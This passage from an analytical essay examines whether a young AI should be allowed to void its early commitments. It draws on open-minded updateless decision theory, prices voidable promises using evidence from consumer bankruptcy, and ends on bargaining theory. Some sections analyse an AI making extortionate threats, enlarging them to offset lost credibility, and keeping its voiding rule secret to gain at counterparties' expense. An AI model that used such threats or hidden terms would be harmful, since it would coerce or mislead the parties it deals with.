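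Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects any predictor to swerve if she always dares, so she adopts that policy. Then the predictor dares, and she realises he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she does what is best from that moment on, she swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and swerves only if that probability is more than 1/10.

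An open-minded Alice will therefore sometimes drive into a crash she can see coming. Suppose she concludes that *p* should have been 1/20. Always daring was then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so it was the right plan even allowing for crazy predictors. A normal predictor would have foreseen that she would stick to it and would have swerved. The predictor she faces has dared, so he must be crazy, but she still follows the plan and crashes. Discovering a new possibility releases her from a plan that now harms her only if considering that possibility from the start would have changed the plan.

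When *p* is above 1/10, a normal predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to revise. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So he dares, although he isn't crazy and would have backed down if she had been closed-minded. Alice scores −1 against him when she could have scored 0.

Macé and colleagues accept this loss because the gain can outweigh it. Alice loses 1 point against a normal predictor by being willing to revise, but saves 9 points against a crazy one. She therefore does better on average when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which again means when *p* is greater than 1/10. This threshold already accounts for the exploitation. If *p* is 1/5, for example, Alice loses 0.8 points on average to normal predictors who exploit her, and gains 1.8 points on average by avoiding crashes. If she accepts that 1/5 was the right probability and wants the plan that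 was best at the outset, she has to put up with being exploited sometimes.

Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version of open-mindedness, in which the agent revises its plan unless revising would let an adversary take advantage of it. If it would, the agent keeps to a plan it would have accepted before its awareness grew. In this game, an unexploitable Alice always dares. If *p* should have been 1/2, she expects to lose 5 points to avoid losing 1. Macé and colleagues think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. They also show that no version can always be both unexploitable and optimal from the outset.

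A harder objection is that open-mindedness may only change the form of the commitment race. If agents revise their plans when they discover strange new opponents, an agent may benefit from becoming one. It could adopt an outlandish strategy, make sure others learn of it, and wait for them to conclude that they should have planned to give way.

Alice is no worse off than if she had known about such opponents from the beginning, provided she sets *p* as she would have set it then. With the same *p*, a fully aware Alice would also have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her in the same way. But she sets *p* after somebody has dared, and she might conclude from one vivid example that such people are common. If she lets the example raise her estimate, she is updating in the ordinary way.

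A lot therefore depends on how she chooses *p*, which the theory takes as given. If she divides the probability equally between the types she knows of, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues think it slightly more realistic for her to consider what kinds of process, such as evolution, produce the opponents she might meet, and how often each kind would produce a crazy one. That might well make *p* less than 1/10. According to a popular principle in the philosophical literature, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same when a new one appears. The principle doesn't determine how probable the new one is, and some philosophers deny that it holds in general.

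An AI with a voidability rule would be less open-minded than Alice. She reconsiders every plan whenever her awareness grows, and owes nobody anything when she changes them. The AI could reconsider only its early commitments, for a limited time, and would have to return what it had received. But the reasoning that justifies Alice's change of plan also justifies letting the AI void a commitment when it discovers a possibility it had never conceived of, if that possibility would have changed its plan.

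Ratification also has an equivalent, which is an open-minded agent's choice to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent would need at least one of three reasons to make this choice. Staying open-minded might take more computing power. The agent might fear that it would later acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Or others might treat it differently if it were closed-minded, for instance because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. An AI deciding whether to confirm an old commitment would weigh much the same reasons, and the last is why a counterparty might pay for the confirmation.

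### The immature AI also writes the rule

The exception in the AI's policy may not be sensible, because the AI has to announce the rule before it makes any commitments, when it is least mature. If it can't judge a bargain, it may not be able to judge which bargains should be voidable either.

One difficulty is that an updateless agent can't list the possibilities it has failed to think of, though it can still allow for them in general terms. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives a formal model of an agent who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete but can't predict what would make her abandon them. She assigns each action a probability *s* of leading to a surprise of this kind, and a value *v* to being surprised. If the action is worth *m* according to her current beliefs, she values it at *sv* + (1 − *s*)*m*. She can revise her estimates of *s* as she gains experience.

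In an example with invented numbers, an AI can choose between two deals. It thinks an ambitious deal in unfamiliar territory is worth 10 if there is no surprise, but the chance of a surprise is 30%. It thinks a modest deal is worth 8 if there is no surprise, and the chance of one is 10%. If the AI values a surprise at −20, the expected value is 1 for the ambitious deal and 5.2 for the modest one. If it values a surprise at +5, the expected values are 8.5 and 7.7. The AI can take account of surprises without describing them, but its choice depends on the value it assigns to them, and it has very little to base that value on. Similarly, an immature AI can write an exception for "anything I haven't thought of that would have changed my mind", but it will be guessing how broad to make the exception and how much credibility to give up for it.

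An AI that tries to defer to a wiser version of itself may bind itself to a theory of judgment that it later rejects. It could promise to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset, but it would have to define "maximally wise" while it is still immature. Suppose the AI is a Bayesian, meaning that it represents its beliefs as probabilities, starts from a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. It defines its wise self as one with its current set of hypotheses, its current principles for choosing a prior, and its current view of what kinds of things exist. If it decides years later that Bayesianism was a mistake and stops thinking in terms of priors, its promise still binds it to do what a perfect Bayesian would have wanted.

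Open-mindedness, as Macé and colleagues define it, would help only partly. It lets an agent revise its plans when it discovers new possibilities, and they hope to extend it to agents that discover better principles for choosing a prior. A more permissive version, "really open-minded updatelessness", would let the agent adopt any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, including a refinement of what it means to be wise. An AI with this policy could give up Bayesianism and still keep its commitments.

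Nobody has worked out how to specify such a policy for an agent with limited time and computing power. A precise definition of wisdom may build in a mistake, as the Bayesian one did. A vague definition lets the AI decide later that wisdom requires whatever is convenient, which turns a competence-based trigger back into an outcome-based one. The specification might also depend on something the AI hasn't thought of. An AI that fears falling behind in a commitment race may bind itself before it has finished writing the exception.

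Immaturity can make an AI too weak as well as too aggressive. Suppose Alice is worried about destructive conflict and commits to accept any offer above 20% of what she and Bob are dividing. She hasn't thought of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If she had, she would have preferred that policy and got better offers from Bob. Someone who drafts the rule with only reckless threats in mind might forget to let the AI void commitments like Alice's.

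The rule is itself an early commitment. If the AI can void it, it can void the parts that protect counterparties, such as the duty to return what it received. If it can't, any mistake it made in drafting the rule is permanent. The best solution is probably to let the mature AI amend the rule for commitments it hasn't yet made, and to keep the old terms for everyone who has already relied on them. Mistakes in the original would still affect the early commitments, which the rule exists to deal with, but not later ones.

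### Learning which prior to use

An immature AI might be able to recognise better judgment without being able to describe it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), an essay about updateless decision theory (UDT), gives a reason to think so. It begins with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a reliable predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent that sees tails pays the $100.

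In the essay, Omega returns every week, forever, with the same offer about the same coin flip. An updateless agent pays every time, because the trade looks as good from the original standpoint as it did in the first week. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, which it knows is not its own.

Paying Omega might still be right if the coin really was fair, but an agent's prior may contain much stranger possibilities. Suppose the prior gave a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward agents for having a policy of ordinary updating. An updateless agent on Earth would then refuse to pay Omega even once, to earn a reward from lizards that don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, and a broad prior can include many hypotheses like this one.

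The essay considers a compromise in which the agent is updateless about recent information but eventually updates on everything, so it would pay Omega for a while and then stop. The essay doesn't endorse this as a principle of rationality, but uses it to show what is missing from standard updateless reasoning, which can leave an agent making the same mistake forever because of something foolish in its prior.

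An imagined critic in the essay objects that an updateless agent gives up value in its actual situation only when it has a good reason to. The critic adds that an agent that updates is inconsistent over time and would want to make itself updateless. The essay replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would not modify itself too, and that one with a broad, foolish prior probably would. A reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. When the critic says that an agent must trust its own prior, the essay points out that Alice can believe that Bob's opinions, or her own later ones, are more accurate than her current opinions without knowing what they are.

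An AI could have good grounds to expect its later judgment to be better without being able to say what it will conclude, just as people choose doctors without being able to do the doctor's job. It might know, for example, that it has thought about bargaining for only a few seconds and will soon have thought about it for years. This partly answers the problem of the immature drafter.

The essay then considers what prior we should give to an AI that already has the correct human values. The critic suggests our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that treated them as equally likely forever would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which is correct and act on that. So an agent that is still working out which prior it ought to use should keep learning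 about that question, even if it is updateless about coin flips.

A young AI is in this position and can plan to keep its commitments however the coins land, but to reconsider them if it finds that it was using the wrong prior. These plans don't conflict as long as it can tell the two kinds of discovery apart. A commenter on the essay suggests one way to do this: be updateless about physics but learn about logic. How a coin landed is a physical fact and a mistake in reasoning is a matter of logic, so this would roughly separate outcome-based triggers from competence-based ones.

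An agent can often work out what its opponents will do just by thinking about them, and this counts as learning about logic. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and an even digit counts as heads. An agent that works out that the digit is odd, and lets this affect its decision, will refuse to pay. But an agent that would refuse gets nothing from Omega if the digit is even.

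Every updateless agent faces some version of this trade-off. Alice can avoid a crash by letting her move depend on what the predictor does, but then he can pressure her into giving way. For each thing she might learn, she has to decide in advance whether to let it affect what she does. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and no single rule is right for all of them. She can't learn everything first and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on what she had learned, which opponents could exploit.

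Some defenders of updatelessness reply that information can't hurt a properly updateless agent, since at worst it can do what it would have done in ignorance. This is true if the agent decided correctly in advance what to respond to, but an AI that decided after a few seconds of thinking about commitment races probably got it wrong. A voidability rule is one way to settle the trade-off for the AI's early commitments. The AI gives up some strength against opponents who can bring new considerations to its attention, but it can correct plans it made without those considerations.

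### Which triggers updateless reasoning permits

An updateless AI can't include triggers for voiding a commitment that are based on regret, on how burdensome performance now is, or on a bad overall result. From the earlier standpoint, each would scare off the counterparties whose help the commitment was meant to secure. The AI can include a trigger based on a possibility it hadn't conceived of, if that possibility would have changed the plan. It can also include one based on defective reasoning or a badly chosen prior, but it must avoid defining the defect so narrowly that it can't later improve the definition.

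Several other reasons for changing one's mind are harder to classify. Gauthier lists three in a footnote but defers discussing them: the agent was wrong about the situation from the start, the situation has since changed in a way the agent couldn't reasonably have anticipated, or the agent's values have changed.

Even a mature AI can be wrong about its situation if its evidence was misleading, and it can face events that nobody could have predicted. Updateless reasoning allows exceptions for either case, but only when they are worth the deals they would lose. The hitchhiker could offer to pay unless bandits rob him on the way to town, and the driver might accept, since he can judge how common bandits are on that road. An exception like this belongs in the terms of the particular deal, where both sides can see it and bargain over it. A general right to void commitments whenever circumstances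 change would put the AI in the same position as the insurer who cancels every policy that loses money.

Suppose an AI cares about a forest, commits to protecting it, and later stops caring about forests. By the values it had when it committed, an exception for this change would have been a terrible idea, because it would release the AI in just the situation the commitment was meant to guard against. But suppose the AI had regarded its early values as a first guess and wanted to find out what it would value after careful thought. It would then have welcomed an exception for the conclusions it reached. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. Updateless reasoning seems to permit this if the early AI wanted its later conclusions to count. However, an AI that somebody has manipulated may also sincerely report that it has thought carefully and changed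 its mind.

A trigger that meets these conditions would have two parts. The AI must show that it made the commitment without considering some possibility, or by a way of reasoning that it has since rejected for reasons unrelated to the commitment. It must also show that an agent without that defect, knowing no more than the AI did about how things would turn out, would have refused to make the commitment. The AI that vowed to punish bullies could easily prove the first part, because it had never thought of the rival standard of fairness. But if it should have expected at the outset that opponents with rival standards would be rare, an agent that had considered them might still have made the vow, and then the vow would have to stand.

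## What counterparties charge for a promise that can be voided

A driver who can't tell whether a passenger is clear-headed enough to be bound to pay the fare will either refuse the ride or charge more. How much more depends on how likely the passenger is to cancel and how much the driver can recover after a cancellation. What a counterparty charges for accepting an AI's voidable promise depends on the same two things.

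### The price of the right

Suppose a counterparty first spends *c* on the AI, for instance by lending it computing power. In return, the AI promises to do something later that is worth *b* to the counterparty. With probability *v*, the AI voids the promise and hands back something worth *r* instead. The counterparty is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result, and it has competitors, so it can't charge more than it needs to break even.

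On average the counterparty receives (1 − *v*)*b* + *vr*, and it accepts the deal if this is at least *c*. The smallest promise it will accept is therefore *b* = (*c* − *vr*)/(1 − *v*).

The numbers from here on are invented, except those from the bankruptcy studies. Let *c* be 100 and *v* be 10%. If the AI returns nothing when it voids, it has to promise 111.1, because nine payments of 111.1 must cover the cost of ten deals. If it returns 80, it has to promise only 102.2.

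As long as the counterparty just breaks even, the AI's average payment equals *c*, whatever *v* and *r* are, so the higher price doesn't make the AI worse off on average. Without restitution, it pays 111.1 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, which averages 100. With restitution, it pays 102.2 nine times in ten and 80 the tenth time, which also averages 100.

The AI gains from the rule when keeping a promise would hurt it more than it would benefit the counterparty. If voiding only moved money between the two sides, the AI would gain nothing. Suppose the AI has promised to run a service for the counterparty for years. In one case in ten, it discovers after maturing that running the service would damage something it cares about. This harm, *H*, is 500, on top of the ordinary cost of doing the work. If the promise is fully binding, the AI pays 100 and suffers an average harm of 50.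 If the AI can void the promise in just those cases, it still pays 100 on average but avoids the harm. It gains *vH*, or 0.1 × 500 = 50, and the counterparty loses nothing.

The rule then works like fairly priced insurance, with the extra 11.1 as the premium. *Personal Bankruptcy and Credit Supply and Demand* (Gropp, Scholz and White, 1996) makes a similar argument about borrowers who can go bankrupt. They keep more of their wealth when things go badly but pay more interest when things go well. Even if lenders raise interest rates enough to recover all their losses, risk-averse borrowers come out ahead, because money matters more to them when they have little of it.

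An AI without the rule might instead pay the counterparty to release it. Suppose the two would split the benefit of a release equally. Competing counterparties who foresee this will accept a promise of only 75, because one time in ten they will collect 325 for a release. The AI's average payment is again 100 and it still avoids the harm, so on average it does as well as it would under the rule. But it must have 325 available when a deal goes wrong, and a young AI may not. The counterparty must also still exist and be willing to bargain. The rule sets in advance the price of a release, when neither side can take advantage of the other.

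### What restitution does to the price

Restitution lowers the price most for the AIs most likely to void. If the AI returns 80, the price falls by about 9 when *v* is 10%, and from 200 to 120 when *v* is 50%. If it returns the full 100, the price is 100 however often it voids, because the counterparty loses nothing when the AI voids.

Full restitution makes the right to cancel nearly worthless to a minor who has borrowed money. But the AI that promised the harmful service can return everything it received, avoid the harm, and still gain 50 on average. The rule loses its value under full restitution only when the burden of the promise is the payment itself.

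Restitution also affects how careful each side is. Suppose the counterparty could cut the risk of voiding from 10% to 5% by explaining the deal better. At the prices above, a better explanation is worth 5.6 to a counterparty who would get nothing back, 1.1 to one who would get 80 back, and nothing to one who would get 100 back and so has no financial reason to make sure the AI understands what it is promising.

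An AI that will owe nothing if it voids a promise has less reason to think hard before making it. Similarly, Adler, Polak and Schwartz (2000), in *Regulating Consumer Bankruptcy*, conclude from a theoretical model that letting bankrupt borrowers keep more of their property insures them better but weakens their incentive to stay solvent, which economists call moral hazard.

The best level of restitution is probably a little below the counterparty's full cost, so that both sides lose when a promise is voided. Going above the full cost would be a mistake because it would give the counterparty a reason to look for confused AIs. If the AI had to return 150, for example, the counterparty would accept a promise of 94.4 and would earn more if the AI voided the promise than if it kept it.

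All this assumes that the AI can pay. If it has used up the computing power and owns nothing else, it can return almost nothing, whatever the rule requires, and counterparties will set their prices with that in mind.

### When no price is high enough

The chance of voiding, treated as fixed so far, might in practice rise with the size of the promise. An AI gains more by escaping a large promise, so it has more reason to misuse the trigger. Even an honest AI might void large promises more often, because the trigger applies when a clear-headed agent would have refused the deal, and clear-headed agents refuse more deals when they have to promise more. A counterparty that demands a larger promise to make up for the risk of voiding can therefore increase that risk.

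Suppose *v* = *b*/400 and the AI returns nothing when it voids.

| Promise | Chance of voiding | Counterparty's average receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 75 |
| 160 | 40% | 96 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 240 | 60% | 96 |
| 300 | 75% | 75 |

The counterparty's expected payment peaks at 100, when the AI promises 200. Raising the promise further makes the offer less attractive. A counterparty whose costs are 100 therefore breaks even only at a promise of 200. If its costs are 101, no promise would cover them, so there is no deal, even if the AI would gain a lot from one.

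Similarly, lenders may turn some borrowers away instead of charging them more. Gropp and colleagues describe a model by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss in which this happens because changing the interest rate changes how risky the borrowers are. Gropp and colleagues add that if lenders can't raise rates enough to make up for a more generous bankruptcy law, they may stop lending altogether.

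If the AI returns 80 in restitution whenever it voids, the most a counterparty can expect to receive rises from 100 to 144, and a counterparty with costs of 100 needs a promise of about 107 instead of 200. If the chance of voiding had stayed at 50%, restitution would have cut the price only to 120. The price falls further because the AI voids less often at a lower price, which in turn lets the counterparty charge less.

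### Careful and careless AIs at one price

Suppose careful AIs void 5% of their promises, careless ones void 45%, and counterparties recover nothing when a promise is voided. If counterparties could tell the two kinds apart, they would ask careful AIs for 105.3 and careless ones for 181.8. If they can't, and the two kinds are equally common, they will expect 25% of promises to fail and ask every AI for 133.3.

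At that price a careful AI pays 126.7 on average and a careless one pays 73.3, so each careful AI in effect gives 26.7 to a careless one. The rule saves the careful AI from a harm of 500 in one case in twenty, which is worth 25 on average. The careful AI would therefore be slightly better off without the rule, although the rule costs nothing on average across all AIs. The economist Michelle White similarly criticized the US bankruptcy system before a 2005 reform, saying it in effect heavily taxed borrowers who repaid their debts.

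Careful AIs may then stop making deals. If what the counterparty supplies is worth 120 to each AI, a careful AI won't pay 126.7 for it. Counterparties then face only careless AIs and raise the price to 181.8, which careless AIs still accept because they expect to pay only 100 on average. Careful AIs go without, although counterparties who recognised them would have supplied them for 105.3.

Restitution of 80 mostly solves this problem too. The common price falls to 106.7 and a careful AI pays 105.3 on average, so it gives only 5.3 to careless AIs and keeps most of its 25. Requiring AIs to return what they received therefore benefits careful AIs, even though they rarely void commitments.

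Counterparties could also try to find out which AIs are careful. Gropp and colleagues imagine lenders facing some borrowers who go bankrupt whenever they would gain financially and others who do so only after illness or losing a job. At first, lenders gain too little from telling the two groups apart to try. As bankruptcy law grows more generous, lenders lose more money to the opportunists, so they check credit histories more thoroughly and reject more people. A careful AI would pay up to 26.7 for a reliable test showing that it was careful, if the alternative were paying the common price without restitution.

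### Risk, ignorance and secrecy

A counterparty that dislikes risk will charge more than one that cares only about averages. Suppose a small firm has 100, stakes all of it on one deal, and values a sum by its square root, so each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. With a 10% chance of losing everything, the firm asks for 123.5. The AI's average payment rises from 100 to 111.1, which reduces its gain from the rule from 50 to about 39. If the AI returns 80 when it voids the deal, the firm asks for only 102.4, barely more than a risk-neutral counterparty would.

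Insurers cope with risk by selling many policies, and a large counterparty could likewise deal with many AIs. This works only if the AIs void their promises for unrelated reasons. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a discovery that entitles one copy to void a promise could entitle thousands of others to void theirs on the same day, which would leave a lender that had spread its money across all of them no safer than the small firm.

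Counterparties may also not know *v*. A risk-neutral counterparty that thinks 5% and 45% equally likely will ask for 133.3, the same as when it faces a mixture of careful and careless AIs. If several counterparties make their own estimates and the AI accepts the lowest offer, the winner will tend to be the one that most underestimated the risk. Experienced counterparties will add a margin to allow for this.

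Under a voidability rule, an AI can't void anything until it has matured, so the promises it keeps before then aren't evidence that it is careful and wouldn't bring the price down. Keeping promises it could have voided would. If an AI is initially equally likely to be careful or careless, and it then keeps five such promises, the probability that it is careful rises to about 94% and the price falls from 133.3 to about 108. Counterparties would have to judge a young AI by what earlier AIs of a similar kind did when they matured, and for the first generation there would be no such evidence.

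An AI could avoid the premium for a while by keeping its rule secret. A counterparty that thought the promise was binding would accept a promise of 100 and receive 90 on average, so the AI would gain 10 at the counterparty's expense. Once one AI had done this, counterparties would suspect the others. If they thought that half of all AIs had secret rules and would void 10% of their promises, they would ask every AI for 105.3. AIs that didn't intend to void anything would pay the extra 5.3 and get no protection for it. Secrecy also fails from the start against a counterparty that can predict the AI well, such as the driver who reads faces.

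Another drawback of a private rule is that nobody could tell whether the AI had adopted it before the deal or invented it afterwards. When the AI announces the terms beforehand, a counterparty can check that the AI is following them.

### A discount for giving up the right

A counterparty that charges 111.1 for a voidable promise needs only 100 for a binding one, so it can offer the AI a discount of 11.1 to waive its right to void. The discount saves the AI nothing on average, because the AI's average payment is 100 either way. By accepting, the AI gives up protection worth 50.

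Suppose the AI is too immature to recognize its own immaturity, and puts its chance of wanting to void the commitment at 1%. It estimates that keeping the right will cost 110 on average and that waiving it will cost 105, which is 100 plus a 1% chance of losing 500. It accepts the discount and thinks it has saved 5. An AI that knew its true chance would refuse. The discount therefore attracts the AIs that most need the right, which is another reason to let an AI void its early waivers.

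Competition among counterparties wouldn't necessarily protect these AIs. White argues in *Bankruptcy Reform and Credit Cards* that making bankruptcy harsher won't stop people from borrowing too much. Many consumers give too much weight to the present, and lenders offer them more credit when they can escape less of their debt, because lending to them becomes more profitable. By the same reasoning, counterparties would make more offers to overconfident AIs if waivers were valid.

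A careful AI might have a better reason to waive its right to void. It would rarely use the right, so it would lose little by waiving it, and the waiver would show counterparties that it was careful. Aghion and Hermalin (1990), in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*, explain why the law might still do well to forbid such waivers. In their model, an entrepreneur knows whether her project is good or bad, but the investor doesn't. She can show that it is good by promising a large payment if it fails, because someone with a good project is less likely to have to pay. But she may then lose her house if she is unlucky, so she might prefer to promise less and have the investor think her project average. Once other good entrepreneurs make the promise, however, an investor will take her refusal as a sign that her project is bad.

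If the law bans such promises, the investor can no longer infer anything from an entrepreneur's failure to make one, and so treats every project as average. An entrepreneur with a bad project is better off because hers now looks average. One with a good project gets slightly worse terms but no longer has to risk her house, so she may be better off too.

The same thing can happen with careful and careless AIs. Suppose voiding prevents a harm of 1,000 and requires no restitution. If both kinds keep their right to void, the careful pay 126.7 on average and the careless 73.3. If the careful start to waive, each pays 100 and suffers an average harm of 50, for a total of 150. Counterparties conclude that anyone who refuses to waive is careless and ask them for 181.8, so the careless pay 100 on average. Both kinds are now worse off. But a careful AI can't improve its position by refusing to waive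 on its own, because counterparties would take it for a careless one and ask for 181.8, and it would pay 172.7 on average. A rule that makes waivers ineffective prevents this outcome.

A ban on waiving the right doesn't always benefit everyone. With a harm of 500, a careful AI loses 125 by waiving and 126.7 by keeping the right at the common price, so a ban leaves it 1.7 worse off. Each careless AI is 26.7 better off, which makes the ban a net gain overall. Aghion and Hermalin also assume that the entrepreneur knows how good her project is. An immature AI may wrongly think it is careful, which strengthens the case for a ban because such an AI would waive a right it was quite likely to need.

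Similarly, Gropp and colleagues explain that under US bankruptcy law, borrowers can't waive their right to protect certain property, and lenders can't get round this by taking a claim over everything a borrower owns. But a lender who financed the purchase of a car can still repossess that car. A voidability rule could likewise stop the AI from pledging to go through with a deal but let it pledge whatever it received under the deal, which would make restitution more certain and so lower the price.

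### What happened when bankruptcy became harder

Consumer bankruptcy offers the best evidence on how such a right affects prices, because it is a publicly known right to shed debts and lenders have had decades to adjust to it. Under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, people give up any property above a limit set by law and escape most of their unsecured debts, such as credit card balances. In 2005 Congress restricted Chapter 7 for people with above-average incomes and required filers to take two courses. The new law also raised the average cost of filing under Chapter 7 from $868 to $1,309.

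Gross, Kluender and colleagues (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, estimate that the law roughly halved the bankruptcy rate. To find out whether lenders passed the savings on to borrowers, they compared people with different credit scores, because the law applied to the whole country at once and left no unaffected states to compare. People with good scores hardly ever went bankrupt, so the law could barely change the risk of lending to them. Among subprime borrowers, those with poor scores, the share who went bankrupt in a year fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points.

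Gross and colleagues combined these changes in risk with data on hundreds of thousands of credit card offers that lenders mailed to households from 2004 to 2007. Before the reform, interest rates for the groups moved in parallel. After Congress passed the law in April 2005, the rates offered to the riskier groups fell relative to the others, even before the law took effect in October. Interest rates fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point drop in the risk of bankruptcy.

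This is close to what the pricing formula implies. When *v* rises from 0 to 1%, a counterparty that gets nothing back raises its price from 100 to about 101. Gross and colleagues built a similar model of competing lenders who just break even, and adjusted it for people who default without filing for bankruptcy. It implies that interest rates should fall by 0.80 to 1.13 points for each point that risk falls. The measured effect is at or just below the bottom of that range, so lenders seem to have passed on much of what they saved. The estimate is rather imprecise, with a margin of error around the 0.9 figure that runs from roughly 0.25 to 1.55.

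In exchange for the lower rates, borrowers lost some of the insurance that bankruptcy provides. Gross and colleagues also studied Californians aged 25 to 64 who were hospitalized without health insurance. A hospital stay raised their chance of going bankrupt within two years by 1.49 percentage points before the reform and by 0.43 points after it. The patients were no better able to pay after the reform, since a stay added about $6,900 to the debts that creditors had sent to collection agencies, compared with about $6,700 before.

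Supporters of the law had said it would stop abuse by people who could afford to repay, but Gross and colleagues found no sign that the average income of bankruptcy filers fell. Making a right harder to use also deters people with good reasons to use it. If drafters add fees and paperwork to a voidability rule to lower the prices counterparties charge, the AIs that give up may well be those with genuine claims.

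The new law also led more than 750,000 extra households to rush to file for bankruptcy before it took effect, and in the last week there were about 13 times as many filings as usual. An AI's counterparties could expect a similar rush to void commitments shortly before its right to void expires, or whenever it announces that it will soon narrow its rule. AIs can probably act on such an announcement faster than people can.

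### Who loses access to credit

Gropp and colleagues used a 1983 survey of 3,706 American households to study people whom lenders turn away, whose losses don't show up in interest rates. States differed widely in how much property they let a bankrupt household keep. Iowa protected $500 of a home's value, while Texas protected all of it. Across the sample, 17.3% of households had been refused credit or had not applied because they expected a refusal. After adjusting for income, age, region and other differences, this share was 5.5 percentage points higher in states with unlimited protection than among the quarter of the sample with the least protection. Among the quarter of households with the fewest assets, the gap was 10.2 points.

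Poorer households that did get credit paid more for it in states that protected more property. Gropp and colleagues estimated that a household with $30,000 in assets would pay 17.8% interest on a car loan in a state that protected $5,000 of property and 20.1% in a state that protected $50,000. They found no significant effect for households in the richer half. The car loan estimates come from only 310 households, so the exact figures are uncertain.

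Where the law protected more of a household's property, richer households borrowed more and poorer ones borrowed less. A typical household with $150,000 in assets would have about $36,000 of debt in a state that protected $6,000 of property, and about $72,000 in a state that protected $50,000. For a similar household with $47,000 in assets, the same change in protection would reduce debt from about $28,000 to about $10,600. Gropp and colleagues conclude that generous bankruptcy laws shift credit from poor households to rich ones, although most policymakers probably think these laws help the poor. States may differ in ways that the survey didn't record, so this evidence is weaker than a before-and-after comparison, but the pattern appears in refusals, interest rates and debts.

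One likely reason is that rich households can offer lenders more security. Young AIs would differ in the same way. An AI with savings, or with a developer that guarantees its debts, can credibly promise restitution, so counterparties would charge it little extra for its right to void. An AI with nothing to return would have to pay the full premium, if anyone would deal with it at all. A voidability rule without some outside source of restitution would therefore be hardest on AIs that have to support themselves.

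### How far the evidence carries over

Lenders had millions of past borrowers to learn from, and credit scores that predicted bankruptcy fairly well. Nobody has comparable records of AIs voiding their commitments. The bankruptcy risks in the credit card study were also small. Before the reform, about 3% of subprime borrowers and 0.3% of other borrowers went bankrupt in a year. The study supports the pricing formula at those rates, but it is weak evidence about an AI that might void a quarter of its promises, a rate at which markets are likely to break down. Lenders also compete for customers. An AI with only one possible supplier of computing power might pay far more than that supplier's costs, with or without a voidability rule.

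Bankruptcy also differs from a voidability rule in what triggers it. People go bankrupt because things have turned out badly for them, whether or not they were fit to judge the loan. Americans can easily get credit cards, even though an exception based on outcomes should drive counterparties away. This seems to be because few people use the right even when they would gain from it. Gross and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% of households could have benefited financially from bankruptcy at a time when just over 1% filed. Fees, trouble and shame deter the others.

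An AI may feel no shame about voiding a commitment and could complete the paperwork in seconds. If it voided whenever the rule allowed and it stood to gain, its *v* could be many times higher than a human borrower's under equally generous terms. For an AI, the trigger itself would have to prevent most of the voiding that fees and shame prevent among people.

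## What the rule does to threats and bargaining positions

Counterparties trust an AI's promises less when it can void them, so both sides may lose a deal they wanted. Its threats also become less credible if it can void them, which hurts the AI and helps its target.

Suppose an AI threatens to do damage worth *D* unless the target hands over something worth *d*. If the target refuses, the AI voids the threat with probability *v*, so the target expects to lose (1 − *v*)*D*. The target gives in only if that expected loss is at least *d*. If *D* is 100 and *d* is 60, the threat works only if *v* is at most 0.4. If *v* is 0.5, the target expects to lose 50 by refusing and 60 by giving in, so it refuses.

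The rule could lead to bigger threats, because the AI can make up for the lost credibility by threatening greater harm. At a *v* of 0.5, a threat of 120 is enough to extract 60. The AI gives up more to keep a larger promise, but it gives up nothing for a larger threat if the target gives in. If the target refuses and the AI doesn't void the threat, the damage is 120 instead of 100.

Restitution also works differently for threats. If the target refuses, the AI has received nothing, so it has nothing to return when it voids the threat. If the target gives in and the AI later finds that it was too immature to make the threat, it seems fair for the AI to return the 60. But a target that expects a refund is easier to extort. If *v* is 0.5 whether the target gives in or refuses, the target loses 30 on average by giving in and 50 by refusing, so the original threat of 100 works again. The AI could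 instead pay the 60 to someone else, which would remove its gain without encouraging the target to give in.

The rule also does nothing about threats with deadlines before the AI matures. A young AI that wants to extort something can set the deadline for tomorrow. To stop this, the rule would need a separate ban on carrying out threats before maturity.

### Bargaining with an easy way out

Negotiators who announce that they will accept no less than a certain share can usually break that commitment, but they suffer some harm if they do. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members before wage talks. The officials may lose their jobs if they then accept much less than they demanded, so management may give in. Similarly, when two governments dispute territory, the one that would suffer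 more from backing down tends to get more of the land.

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) describes two bargainers who each announce the share of a cake they want and can later accept less at a loss. If the announced shares add up to more than the whole cake, the Nash bargaining solution determines the division, taking those losses into account. If A loses *k*<sub>A</sub> for each unit it concedes from its announced share, and B loses *k*<sub>B</sub>, A's share is (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>)/(2 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>).

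Suppose the two demands overlap slightly. If A wins the overlap, it gains the overlap itself and avoids the penalty for conceding it, a total of 1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> per unit. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so it awards the overlap to the side whose gain would rise by the larger percentage. Each side can profit by demanding more as long as it would win the overlap. Neither can once their shares are in the ratio 1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> to 1 + *k*<sub>B</sub>.

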